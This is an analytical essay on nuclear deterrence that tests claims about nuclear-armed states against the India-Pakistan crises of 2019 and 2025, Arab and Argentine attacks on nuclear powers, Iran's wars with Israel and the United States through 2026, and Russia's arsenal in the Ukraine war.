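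In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed at least 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in Kashmir. Twelve days later Indian Mirage jets bombed what India called a Jaish-e-Mohammed training camp near Balakot, which lies outside Kashmir. India had not bombed Pakistani territory that it does not claim since 1971. Indian officials said the strike had killed many militants. Pakistan said the bombs had fallen on a hillside, and commercial satellite images later showed the main buildings still standing.

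Pakistani jets crossed into Indian Kashmir the next morning and dropped bombs near military sites. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured its pilot, while Indian air defences mistakenly shot down an Indian helicopter. India said it had downed a Pakistani F-16, but American officials reportedly counted Pakistan's F-16s and found none missing.

That day a Pakistani military spokesman drew attention to a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials told Western governments that India was moving missiles. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, later wrote that each side believed the other was preparing for nuclear war, and that American diplomats took a few hours to convince each that the other was not. Sood suspected that this account was somewhat exaggerated. Pakistan returned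 the pilot on 1 March. Modi presented the return as a result of Indian pressure, while Pakistan called it a gesture of peace.

### Four days in May 2025

*Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) described the next conflict as the worst direct military violence between the two countries since Kargil. On 22 April, gunmen killed 25 tourists and a Muslim tour guide near Pahalgam, in Indian Kashmir, after picking out the Hindus. The Resistance Front, a group with ties to Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed the attack and later withdrew the claim. India blamed Pakistan, which called the attack a staged operation and asked for an international investigation.

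According to Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war*, few of India's partners pressed it to prove that Pakistan was responsible, because they had come to assume so from Pakistan's long record of supporting such groups. India suspended the treaty under which the two countries share the Indus rivers. Pakistan closed its airspace to Indian aircraft and called the suspension an act of war.

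In the early hours of 7 May India attacked nine sites in 25 minutes, using air-launched missiles, guided bombs and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target. Two of the sites were the headquarters of Lashkar-e-Taiba at Muridke and of Jaish-e-Mohammed at Bahawalpur, both in Punjab, Pakistan's richest province and the army's main recruiting ground. India said it had killed 100 militants, while Pakistan said 31 civilians had died. The Indian army then told the Pakistani army that India had hit no military targets and that the operation was over unless Pakistan escalated.

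Pakistani fighters had already engaged the attackers. The Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta*, by the Pakistani scholar Rabia Akhtar, reports that more than 40 Pakistani and more than 80 Indian aircraft took part in the battle. Pilots on both sides stayed in their own airspace and fired missiles at opponents they often could not see.

Over the next three nights both countries launched hundreds of drones, partly to find the other's air defences and make them waste missiles. India also attacked radars. India said Pakistan targeted 15 military sites with drones on the night of 7 May and 36 places with drones and missiles the next night. Pakistan denied the second attack, which made it hard for outsiders to judge whether India's next strikes were a proportionate reply.

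India attacked air bases last, firing cruise missiles, including the BrahMos, at about nine Pakistani airfields on the night of 9 May and the following morning. One was Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the army and of the organisation that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan attacked 26 Indian targets with missiles, rockets and drones. Sood described the Indian strikes as retaliation for these attacks, but Arif, in *Escalation and Restraint*, a Pakistani account from an air-power institute in Islamabad, wrote that the Indian strikes came first.

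Each side exaggerated its success:

- *Indian aircraft.* Pakistan first claimed five and later more. India initially denied any losses, but on 31 May its most senior officer, General Anil Chauhan, admitted some without giving a number. NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* lists four: a Rafale, a Mirage, a MiG-29 and a Sukhoi-30. The head of the French air force said he had seen evidence of three.
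- *Pakistani aircraft.* In August India claimed to have shot down five fighters and a larger plane. Pakistan denied losing any in the air, and India published no wreckage.
- *Air bases.* Pakistan said it had knocked out Indian S-400 air-defence batteries at Adampur and Bhuj. Modi visited Adampur on 13 May and had himself photographed in front of an S-400 launcher. Satellite images showed damaged hangars and runways at several Pakistani bases, and much less damage at the Indian ones.
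- *Deaths.* Pakistan reported about 50 of its people killed, 40 of them civilians. India reported between 20 and 30, mostly civilians under shellfire near the Line of Control.

The evidence best supports the view that Pakistan did better in the air battle on the first night and India did better with missiles on the last. Christopher Clary came to a similar view in an early independent assessment for the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), according to a summary in QOSHE's *India Performed Creditably In May 2025 India-Pakistan War, Says Stimson Centre Analyst* (2026). India lost some aircraft but struck deep into Pakistan, which proved badly vulnerable to air attack.

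Nuclear signals were weaker than in 2019, although the fighting was much heavier. On 9 May American officials heard reports that Pakistan was about to convene the National Command Authority, and by the next morning the reports were public. Khawaja Asif, again the defence minister, then said that no meeting had taken place. Pakistan may have wanted to alarm Washington without making a threat, or officials may have disagreed about whether to meet. Neither country openly raised the alert level of its nuclear forces, and both kept to a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities.

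On 8 May the US vice-president, JD Vance, called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". A day later he phoned Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation, and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir. On the afternoon of 10 May the two armies' directors of military operations spoke and agreed to stop fighting at 5 p.m. President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did and said the United States had mediated it. Pakistan thanked him, but India said the two armies had agreed the ceasefire between themselves after Pakistan asked for a truce.

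These accounts are partly compatible. The telephone calls took place, and the Stimson Center credited mainly American diplomacy, but the terms went through the military channel. Outsiders cannot establish whether India would have stopped anyway. It had hit the bases it wanted to and had said from the first night that it did not want a longer war.

### How close did they come?

The fighting of May 2025 is consistent with only the weaker version of claim 1, that nuclear-armed states do not fight each other for something close to survival. Neither country tried to take territory, and both kept their armies and navies mostly in reserve. In their earlier full-scale wars, by contrast, Indian troops reached the outskirts of Lahore (1965) and India helped to break Pakistan in two (1971).

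Sood thought that leaders on both sides had managed these crises rather skilfully. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) attributed the end of that crisis to "mutual confidence", meaning that each government trusts the other not to force a humiliating defeat on it or use nuclear weapons, because both fear nuclear war. Each crisis since 2016 has also ended with an outcome that both governments could call a victory.

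The Brookings commentary was more sceptical, calling much of the fighting improvised and opportunistic and warning against trusting officials' later claims that they had carefully controlled the risks. Indian television had falsely reported that the port of Karachi was in ruins and that Pakistan's army chief was under arrest. Five crises without nuclear use are some evidence of skill, but they are too few to show that the risk in each was low.

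### The dispute over causes

Kapur argues that nuclear weapons helped cause these crises, because the danger of escalation shields Pakistan when it launches small attacks. Pakistani leaders said much the same. Benazir Bhutto, twice prime minister, told Kapur that the army had shown her a plan like Kargil in 1989 and again in 1996, and that the army was confident India could not respond with a conventional war. She said she rejected the plan because Pakistan lacked the diplomatic strength to hold the territory it seized.

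Ganguly (2008), in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, accepted that Pakistan became bolder as its arsenal grew, but doubted that the arsenal was the cause. The Soviet army left Afghanistan at about the same time, which freed fighters and money for another holy war, and an uprising in Indian Kashmir gave Pakistan somewhere to send them. Kapur listed the same two developments but treated the nuclear capability as equally important. The effects of the three are hard to separate because they all arrived within a few years of each other.

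Scholars disagree more sharply about why India stayed behind the Line of Control in 1999. Ganguly compared Kargil with 1965, when Pakistan sent infiltrators into Kashmir and India responded by invading Pakistani Punjab, although it had an untested prime minister and an army still recovering from its defeat by China in 1962. In 1999 India was much stronger, with two attacking corps ready in Punjab, and it had a nationalist government, an angry public and an election coming. Ganguly did not believe that world opinion could have restrained a government that had defied it a year earlier by testing nuclear weapons. That left fear of nuclear war as the explanation, though Ganguly admitted that he had inferred this and had no public statements to prove it.

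Kapur asked the people who had decided that India would not cross the Line of Control in 1999. General V. P. Malik, then the army chief, said that the government wanted international support and thought restraint would win it. By early June India was also confident of winning without crossing the line. Malik, Vajpayee and the national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, all said that they would have crossed it, or seriously considered doing so, if the battle had gone badly. But Malik conceded that Pakistan's nuclear weapons had led India to rule out full-scale war.

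Former leaders have an obvious reason to deny that they were afraid. Kapur replied that these men admitted to being deterred from a full-scale war, so they could also have admitted to being deterred from more limited action. But three years earlier, Kapur himself had attributed India's caution at Kargil at least partly to concern about a nuclear response.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the two decisions are considered separately. Ganguly's comparison with 1965 concerns a major invasion, and Kapur agrees that nuclear weapons helped to prevent one. They disagree about whether nuclear weapons also kept Indian jets behind the Line of Control, and later events favour Kapur. India crossed the line in 2016, bombed beyond Kashmir in 2019 and hit air bases in Punjab in 2025, while Pakistan's arsenal kept growing. Ganguly's explanation for the jets could still be right only if Indian leaders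 had come to think nuclear retaliation less likely, and there is some evidence that they did. Kapur found that after Kargil many Indian officials began to regard Pakistan's threats as bluff, and one senior officer said that Pakistan would not use nuclear weapons "until it is half gone".

This change fits poorly with Kapur's larger theory, in which the stronger side holds back. The theory fits the record well up to 2008. The weaker state or militants linked to it started each crisis, and India either stayed on its own side of the line or did not fight. Since 2016 India has been the first to send its armed forces across, each time further than before. That behaviour looks more like Snyder's version of the paradox. Both mechanisms can operate at once, since Pakistan may rely on the danger of a large war while India relies on being able to fight a limited one safely.

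The theory also depends on Pakistan having chosen these attacks, which is clear only for Kargil. Kapur claimed only that Pakistan's government had built up the groups behind the attacks of 2001 and 2002, not that it had ordered the attacks.

Vipin Narang's *Posturing for Peace?* (2009) shifted attention from whether Pakistan had nuclear weapons to how it planned to use them. Pakistan threatens to use them early against a conventional attack, a posture Narang called asymmetric escalation. This may be the best posture for deterring India, but Narang argued it had also let Pakistan pursue its old aims more aggressively. To make the threat believable, Pakistan must be able to release its weapons quickly, which makes theft or unauthorised use more likely.

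### How the two states adapted

After 2002, Indian planners looked for an attack that could start before foreign diplomats arrived and would be too shallow to provoke a nuclear reply. In their plan, known as Cold Start, three to five division-sized groups would enter Pakistan within 72 to 96 hours of an order. They would advance 20 to 80 km, damage Pakistani forces and hold a strip of land to bargain with. Officials long denied that India had adopted the plan, but the army chief, Bipin Rawat, acknowledged the doctrine in 2017.

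Pakistan answered with the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile that it first tested in 2011 and whose range is now 70 km. Pakistan intended it for use against advancing Indian troops, probably on Pakistani soil. It became part of "full spectrum deterrence", Pakistan's policy of keeping nuclear options against small and large attacks. NATO had reasoned the same way during the Cold War. In 2007 a Pakistani brigadier told Kapur that the nuclear threshold would fall as India's conventional advantage grew.

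The credibility problem is especially severe for the Nasr. India says it will answer any nuclear attack massively, whether the weapon is tactical or strategic, so using even one Nasr could lead to the destruction of Pakistan's cities. The Nasr is also meant for use against armoured columns on Pakistani soil, and India has instead sent commandos who left before dawn and launched missiles from its own airspace. If the Nasr did deter a ground invasion, it probably helped to push India towards air power.

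In May 2025 Pakistan had no usable nuclear response to a cruise missile strike on a runway. It responded with conventional weapons and then began acquiring more. In August 2025 Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif announced an Army Rocket Force Command, separate from the nuclear forces and armed with conventional rockets and missiles such as the Fatah series. Dawn's *How South Asian military calculus has changed after May 2025* (2026) described the new rocket formations as a way to threaten important targets deep inside India without trying to match India's forces overall. It judged that Pakistan was strengthening its conventional retaliation instead of lowering the nuclear threshold.

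The clashes are some of the best evidence against claim 3, that a nuclear-armed state does not need strong conventional forces. Few states have relied as openly as Pakistan on nuclear weapons to make up for a weaker army. Those weapons may well have prevented an invasion, but they did not stop India from striking Pakistan's air bases.

India drew its own lessons from the conflict. Dawn reported more emphasis on deep air strikes, satellite surveillance and joint commands for the three services, and Arif reported an order for 114 Rafale fighters. India must also plan for Chinese help to Pakistan, so a conventional force sized for Pakistan alone may no longer be enough. Sood cited early assessments that China had supplied Pakistan with critical real-time information during the fighting.

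On 12 May 2025 Modi announced that India had only paused its operation. He said India would treat any terrorist attack as an act of war, would not yield to "nuclear blackmail" and would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments behind them. This policy left the government more discretion than it seemed to. On 10 November a car explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi killed more than a dozen people. Indian investigators linked the suspects to Jaish-e-Mohammed, but most of them were Indian citizens, and India did not strike Pakistan.

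If another conflict comes, India will have fewer easy targets. The Brookings commentary noted that India has already hit the two best-known militant headquarters, so it may feel pressure to strike Pakistani intelligence or military sites. The two armies seem to rank weapons by how alarming they are, with artillery at the bottom, drones in between and ballistic missiles near the top, but they have never agreed on the ranking. Arif warned that Pakistan could mistake a BrahMos for a nuclear missile in a crisis, though India treats it as a conventional weapon.

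Geography makes this worse. Dawn pointed out that many of Pakistan's critical military sites lie close to the border, so conventional strikes could reach infrastructure connected to its nuclear deterrent early in a war. Posen called this route to nuclear use inadvertent escalation. A separate rocket force may reduce the danger in the other direction, since India would have more reason to assume that an incoming Fatah is conventional, but Indian officers would have only a few minutes to identify the missile.

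## Why do states without nuclear weapons attack states that have them?

Egypt, Syria, Argentina, Iraq and Iran have all attacked nuclear-armed states. Pakistan could threaten India with nuclear retaliation if a war went badly, but none of these five states could make such a threat. Their attacks contradict the claim that nobody attacks a nuclear-armed state, at least as stated.

The political scientist Paul Avey gives the fullest explanation in *Tempting Fate* (2019). He argues that a weak state can fight a nuclear power because using nuclear weapons would have serious drawbacks for the state that owns them. The weak state can limit its aims, so that the nuclear power would gain little from using the weapons. It can also add to the drawbacks by keeping chemical or biological weapons in reserve, finding outside support or relying on the world's disapproval of nuclear use.

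The theory implies, oddly, that a non-nuclear state with a strong army should be more cautious than one with a weak army, because a strong army could threaten something vital and so provoke a nuclear reply. Mehta, in *Book Review Roundtable*, objected that the attacker also has to guess correctly where the nuclear threshold lies, and that different leaders may put it in different places.

### Egypt and Syria, 1973

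On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in the Sinai peninsula and the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured from them in 1967. Israel did not admit to having nuclear weapons, but Terrill (2009), in *Escalation and Intrawar Deterrence During Limited Wars in the Middle East*, noted that the American government had believed since the late 1960s that Israel either had some or could assemble them quickly. By the second day Egypt had about 90,000 men and 850 tanks across the Suez Canal. Syria sent 1,400 tanks against 177 Israeli tanks in the Golan Heights.

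Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted the Sinai back. He thought that neither Israel nor the United States would negotiate seriously with a country that had lost so badly in 1967, so he planned to cross the canal, hold a strip on the far bank and regain the rest through diplomacy. Egypt's army could not safely advance beyond the range of its anti-aircraft missiles along the canal. Syria hoped to retake the whole Golan within a day and then get a ceasefire through the United Nations. To bring Syria into the war, Egypt showed it a plan to conquer all of Sinai, which Egyptian commanders had already rejected as unrealistic.

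Sadat also tried to make Israel hesitate before escalating. He persuaded the Soviet Union to supply Scud missiles, and Egypt had at least 18 when the war began. He told a journalist that Egypt had biological weapons "in the refrigerators" and would use them if Israel used its own. Egypt never said what these weapons were.

These precautions fit Avey's theory well, but there is little direct evidence of how much Israel's nuclear weapons affected the plan. *The Israeli “Nuclear Alert” of 1973* (Colby, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) reported that Sadat told the Israeli defence minister Ezer Weizman in 1977 that he had never meant to go deeper into Sinai because "he knew what Israel had". Sadat said this four years after the war, and Egypt's security archives are still closed. The Israeli scholar Yair Evron thought that the weapons hardly mattered, because Sadat never expected to get past the mountain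 passes 30 to 40 km east of the canal. Colby and colleagues thought that the weapons probably helped limit his aims, but that he worried more about Israel's conventional forces and American intervention.

Conventional deterrence failed in 1973 as well. *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory* (Cohen and Davis, 2012) describes how American officials had expected Israel's overwhelming conventional superiority to prevent an attack. Sadat attacked anyway because he found the existing situation intolerable. By late October Israel had crossed the canal and surrounded an Egyptian army, but Egypt recovered the Sinai under a 1979 peace treaty.

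### Argentina and the Falklands, 1982

On 2 April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic with about 1,800 inhabitants and fewer than a hundred Royal Marines. It later garrisoned them with more than 10,000 troops. Argentina had claimed the islands for well over a century, and its military government, led by General Leopoldo Galtieri, also wanted a success to distract people from a recession and growing protests. Britain sent a fleet 13,000 km and retook the islands by 14 June. The war killed 255 British servicemen, 649 Argentines and three islanders.

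Britain had nuclear missile submarines, and some ships in the fleet carried nuclear depth charges, as the British government admitted in 2003. Galtieri had good reasons to ignore these weapons. Argentina was not threatening Britain itself, and a nuclear attack over a few thinly populated islands would have appalled Britain's allies. But there is little sign that his government considered these reasons. It expected Britain to protest and then negotiate, not to fight. The invasion is therefore clear evidence against claim 2 but weak evidence for Avey's theory, in which the attacker considers the nuclear arsenal and finds a way to attack without provoking its use.

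### Iraq's missiles, 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition began bombing Iraq on 17 January 1991. The next day Iraq began firing modified Scud missiles at Israel, which was not in the coalition. By late February it had fired about 40 at Israel, mostly at Tel Aviv and Haifa, and a similar number at Saudi Arabia and its neighbours. The missiles killed two Israelis directly. Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, wanted Israel to retaliate, because Arab governments might then have left the coalition to avoid fighting on Israel's side. The United States pressed Israel hard to stay out of the war, and Israel did.

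Historians know more about Saddam's reasoning than about Sadat's or Galtieri's, because American forces later captured recordings and minutes of his meetings. Reid Pauly noted in Mehta's roundtable that Saddam recognised before invading Kuwait that the United States might intervene and even use nuclear weapons. Saddam thought it would hold back because of the damage to its reputation and because Iraq had chemical weapons. He was not completely confident, since Iraq spent heavily on civil defence.

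All the missiles that Iraq fired had conventional warheads. Nuclear deterrence may explain this, since the United States had warned Iraq against using chemical or biological weapons, but Terrill cautioned against overstating its role. Saddam feared American nuclear weapons, but he also expected his army to fight the coalition to a standstill, so he saw less need to escalate. The evidence about his thinking also concerns the United States more than Israel, and a nerve-gas attack on Tel Aviv might have brought a very different response than a conventional attack.

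Three of Avey's four main cases, including this one, involve confrontations with the United States. Ariel Petrovics, another contributor to the roundtable, pointed out that the United States may be unusually restrained, in which case the theory might not apply to other nuclear powers.

### Iran, Israel and the United States, 2024 to 2026

| | What came before | What Iran launched | Deaths in Israel |
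|---|---|---|---|
| 13-14 April 2024 | Israel bombed an Iranian consular building in Damascus | More than 300 drones and missiles | None |
| 1 October 2024 | Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah and Hamas | About 180 ballistic missiles | None |
| 13-24 June 2025 | Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and commanders | More than 500 ballistic missiles and about 1,000 drones | About 30 |
| 28 February to early April 2026 | The United States and Israel attacked Iran | More than 2,100 ballistic missiles, 5,000 drones and 50 cruise missiles, at several countries | 23 |

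For decades Iran had fought Israel mainly through allied armed groups such as Hezbollah. In April 2024 it attacked Israel from its own territory for the first time. It warned neighbouring countries beforehand, and Israel and its partners shot down almost everything Iran launched. Israel replied with a small strike near Isfahan. Iran attacked again in October with much less warning, and dozens of missiles got through, many of them hitting an air base. Israel then bombed Iranian air defences and missile factories.

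Israel began the June 2025 war to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. The United States joined on 22 June by bombing three nuclear sites, and the next day Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar, again after a warning. When the war ended, Iran's highly enriched uranium was still in the country, probably buried under the bombed sites, according to AP's *Here’s where things stand after a tentative, 2-week Iran ceasefire took effect* (2026).

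On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran fired at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's traded oil. By mid-April the fighting had killed at least 3,000 people in Iran, more than 2,100 in Lebanon and 13 American service members, according to WSOC-TV's *The Latest*.

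A ceasefire in early April stopped the heaviest fighting, but later agreements failed. The United States began blockading Iranian ports that month. It lifted the blockade briefly in June, after the two governments signed a 60-day memorandum, and restored it on 14 July, according to Soha's *Iran cảnh báo ngừng xuất khẩu dầu* (2026). In practice, the truce had lasted little more than a week, according to Al Bawaba's *US-Iran ceasefire expires today* (2026). The memorandum expired on 17 August without a permanent deal.

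By early December 2026 the war had become a struggle over shipping. In the second half of November Iran hit at least 15 commercial ships leaving the Strait of Hormuz under American protection, according to Swan, Schmitt and Bergman in *Iran targets ships, downs US drones as Strait of Hormuz fighting escalates*. It also destroyed the radar of an American air-defence battery in Bahrain. The United States had lost 69 large drones since February and was bombing Iranian missile sites along the strait almost every other day. On 4 December, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*, Iran repeated that its seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable, and President Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had formed a government.

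The Israeli and American arsenals did not stop Iran from attacking Israeli cities, American bases or ships under American protection. After nine months of war with these two nuclear powers, Iran still has not reopened the strait or accepted their terms on its nuclear programme. Its refusal is some evidence against claim 4, that nuclear weapons let a state get its way by threat, but it mostly shows the limits of bombing and blockade.

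Iran's two attacks in 2024 are better evidence against claim 2 than its much larger ones in 2026. Pauly noted that a threat is unlikely to work on a government that expects punishment whatever it does. Once the United States and Israel had killed Khamenei, Iran's leaders had little reason to think that restraint would save them. In 2024 they could have chosen not to retaliate, but they still fired at a nuclear-armed state.

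Park (2026), in *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling*, argues that nuclear weapons still limited what Iran could do. On this account, Israel felt free to attack Iran in June 2025 because Iran could not threaten Israel's survival without risking a nuclear response. Russia, Iran's partner, stayed out for fear of a clash with the United States.

Nuclear weapons plausibly put a ceiling on how far attackers go, but it is hard to find in Iran's behaviour. Iran is about 1,000 km from Israel and has no army that could get there, so it could not have conquered Israel even without the nuclear threat. Its caution towards the United States also has a non-nuclear explanation. Swan and colleagues reported that Iranian officials privately admit they cannot destroy American warships and do not want to restart an all-out war. There would be better evidence for a ceiling if Iran had an especially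 destructive weapon and chose not to use it. Israeli officials have warned that Iran might use chemical weapons. It has not done so, but outsiders do not know whether it has a usable stock.

### Why nuclear powers accept defeat

The United States had about 30,000 nuclear warheads during the Vietnam War and lost to an opponent that had none. About 58,000 Americans died. The last American combat troops left in 1973, and North Vietnam captured Saigon two years later. In Afghanistan, guerrillas outlasted two nuclear powers. The Soviet army left in 1989 after losing about 15,000 soldiers, and the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021 as the Americans were leaving.

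Nuclear threats did not help the United States much either. In October 1969 President Richard Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces, hoping to frighten the Soviet Union into pressuring North Vietnam, but North Vietnam did not change its position.

One reason is that nuclear weapons are not very useful against guerrillas. In 1967 four scientists advising the Pentagon studied the possible use of nuclear weapons in Vietnam. They found few suitable targets, because enemy troops moved in small groups through forest. They also warned that if the Soviet Union or China gave similar weapons to the other side, the large American bases would be much better targets. In Afghanistan the Taliban lived among the people the United States was trying to win over.

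Some commanders saw a use for nuclear weapons in Vietnam. In early 1968 General William Westmoreland, the American commander there, had plans drawn up to bring them into the country in case the marine base at Khe Sanh was about to fall. President Lyndon Johnson stopped the planning when he learned of it.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald gives more weight to a norm against nuclear use, which she calls the nuclear taboo. She argues that leaders came to see using nuclear weapons first as wrong, or at least as something a civilised country does not do. Eisenhower talked of nuclear weapons as ordinary munitions in the 1950s, but few presidents since have done so, which supports her view. Surveys suggest that the American public has absorbed the norm less well. In a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, about 60 per cent of Americans surveyed about an imaginary war with Iran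 would have approved of a nuclear attack that killed two million Iranian civilians, if it avoided an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers.

Leaders may also fear setting a precedent, even if they have no moral objection to using nuclear weapons. A state that used one to escape defeat in a small war would make it easier for others to do the same, and would give every country without the bomb a reason to get one. The United States would have a lot to lose, because it usually has the stronger conventional forces. This fear is difficult to separate from the norm against nuclear use, since both make a government worry about how the rest of the world would react. The difference would probably become clear after a first use, because governments that had held back mainly to avoid setting a precedent would have less reason to do so, whereas the norm might survive.

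An attacker without nuclear weapons needs to know only that its opponent will hold back, not why. Avey found that such attackers expected interests rather than morals to restrain their opponents. Alexander Lanoszka replied in Mehta's roundtable that Avey's Soviet, Chinese and Egyptian cases came too early to test this, before the nuclear taboo had taken hold in the United States or Israel. That leaves only Iraq, where Saddam did count on the damage that using nuclear weapons would do to America's reputation.

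### Did deterrence still limit these wars?

Supporters of deterrence can reply that no attacker has tried to conquer or destroy a state that already had nuclear weapons. Argentina wanted the Falkland Islands, Iraq wanted to split the coalition against it, and Iran was retaliating. China, which had a far larger army than any of them, fought American troops in Korea but did not attack the United States. These cases therefore do not refute the weaker version of claim 2.

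The idea that nuclear weapons deter non-nuclear states from trying to destroy a nuclear-armed state has had few tests, because very few non-nuclear states could have done so. The 1973 Arab-Israeli war is the best test, because Egypt and Syria both bordered territory that Israel held, had large armies and had joined the invasion of Israel in 1948, when it had no nuclear weapons.

Syria limited its attack on Israel in 1973. On 7 October its forces were only a few kilometres from the Israeli towns of Galilee, but they had orders not to go beyond the Golan and the Jordan river without further permission. Syria had no long-range weapons to answer a nuclear attack with, and Terrill thought this might be one reason for its caution.

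But Egypt and Syria would probably have fought the 1973 war in much the same way if Israel had not had nuclear weapons. Neither had the supplies for a deep invasion, and Sadat thought the United States would step in before it let Israel be overrun. When Egyptian tanks advanced beyond their missile cover on 14 October, they were heavily defeated within hours. Israel's nuclear weapons may therefore have limited the attackers' aims, but the war does not show that they did.

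The attackers' limited aims were also much less obvious to Israel. Sadat had tried to let Washington know that he did not intend to conquer Israel, but Israeli leaders had no firm assurance of this when the war began. Israel lost 49 aircraft, an eighth of its air force, in the first four days. On 7 October the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, told colleagues that the survival of the state was at stake.

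Colby and colleagues thought it likely that Dayan then proposed preparing nuclear weapons for a possible demonstration, and that the prime minister, Golda Meir, and other ministers turned him down. They also concluded that Israel probably took some precautionary steps with its nuclear forces, though *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair* disputes that Israel manipulated its arsenal at all. If Colby and colleagues are right, the war stayed conventional both because Egypt's aims were small and because Meir rejected the advice of a defence minister who believed that Israel was fighting for its life.

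## What has Russia's nuclear arsenal done in the war in Ukraine?

Ukraine has fought a nuclear-armed state for almost five years without nuclear weapons of its own. Ukraine gave up the warheads on its territory after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Chyba pointed out that the memorandum set no penalty for breaking this promise beyond an appeal to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022.

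Unlike Egypt or Argentina, Ukraine did not choose its war, so its decision to fight is poor evidence about deterrence. Better evidence comes from three later decisions: how far NATO would help Ukraine, whether Ukraine would carry the war into Russia, and whether Russia would attack the countries arming Ukraine.

### The war in December 2026

Russia planned to take Kyiv within days but now holds only about a fifth of Ukraine, including Crimea. LBC's *Could the war in Ukraine be over in 2027?* put the dead at at least 16,000 civilians, 100,000 soldiers on the Ukrainian side and 280,000 Russian servicemen. A Western government estimated that November 2026 was the Russian army's worst month yet, with nearly 70,000 soldiers killed or badly wounded. Bloomberg published the estimate, and the Estonian broadcaster ERR repeated it in *Ukraina, USA, EL ja NATO teatasid valmisolekust alustada Venemaaga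 rahuläbirääkimisi*.

These losses have brought very little territory. *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted* (Cole, 2026) compared maps from May and November and found that the front line had hardly changed, with Ukraine gaining slightly in the autumn. Talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November produced a prisoner exchange, but Russia still demanded that Ukraine withdraw from the Donbas, its eastern industrial region. As of 4 December, no date had been set for another round (Fenbert, 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*). The CIA director thought that Putin might consider diplomacy if Ukraine survived the winter (Culverwell, 2026, *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails*).

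### Did the arsenal keep NATO out?

Before the invasion began, President Joe Biden ruled out sending American troops to Ukraine. In March 2022 he refused to enforce a no-fly zone, which would have meant shooting down Russian aircraft, and said that a direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be a third world war.

Keeping NATO's forces out is the clearest thing the arsenal has achieved for Russia, and it fits claim 1, that nuclear-armed states do not fight each other. Chyba thought even Russia knew it would lose a conventional war against NATO, so conventional weakness does not explain Biden's decision. The lack of a treaty does not fully explain it either. The United States had no treaty obligation to defend Kuwait in 1990, but it led a coalition that drove out Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because the Russian army was much more capable than the Iraqi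 one, so a war would have brought heavy losses even without nuclear weapons, but Biden gave escalation as his reason.

It is harder to tell whether the arsenal delayed weapons, because American officials usually had other reasons for waiting.

| Weapon | First American position | Later decision | Other reasons for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot air defence | Refused in early 2022 | Approved in December 2022 | American trainers might have to enter Ukraine |
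| Abrams tanks | Resisted throughout 2022 | Approved in January 2023 | Difficult to maintain and supply |
| F-16 fighters | Refused in January 2023 | Allies allowed to send them from May 2023 | Ukraine did not need them yet |
| ATACMS ballistic missiles | Refused in 2022 | Ukraine first used them in October 2023, and inside Russia in November 2024 | Small American stocks |

Some of these reasons were plausible. The Abrams is hard to maintain, as Fortune (2023) reported at the time. The concern about Patriot trainers (The Washington Times, 2023) was itself partly about escalation, since Russia might have killed them. Abutaleb, Birnbaum and Francis (2024) found that Biden's aides attributed his decisions much more to policy than to fear. Pentagon officials denied that fear of escalation played any role, according to The Day's *Biden shows growing appetite to cross Putin's red lines*. Critics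 such as the Republican congressman Michael McCaul thought this fear explained repeated delays.

ATACMS is the critics' strongest example. For about a year after supplying the missiles, the United States still forbade Ukraine to fire them into Russia. Training and maintenance cannot explain that restriction. The Pentagon argued that Russia had moved its best aircraft out of range, but fear of the Russian reaction is the simpler explanation. Britain had approved its own long-range missile, the Storm Shadow, for Ukraine in May 2023.

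Biden lifted the ban in November 2024, nearly 1,000 days into the invasion (Hancock 2024, *Timeline*). On 19 November Ukraine hit an ammunition depot in Russia's Bryansk region, and Putin signed a new nuclear doctrine the same day, according to ABC News' *The week that upped the stakes of the Ukraine war*. Two days later Russia attacked Ukraine with a new type of ballistic missile that carried several re-entry vehicles. Putin linked the missile to Russia's nuclear forces and threatened countries that supported strikes on Russian soil. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, judged that such threats were still largely rhetorical (summary in the Kyiv Post).

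Chyba described the American approach as a series of tests. The United States sent a slightly more powerful weapon or relaxed a restriction, watched for a reaction, and went a step further if Russia only complained. This limited the risk at each step, but it also gave Russia months to prepare for each new weapon. Coffey, at the Hudson Institute, argued that the approach left Ukraine always reacting to the last Russian attack.

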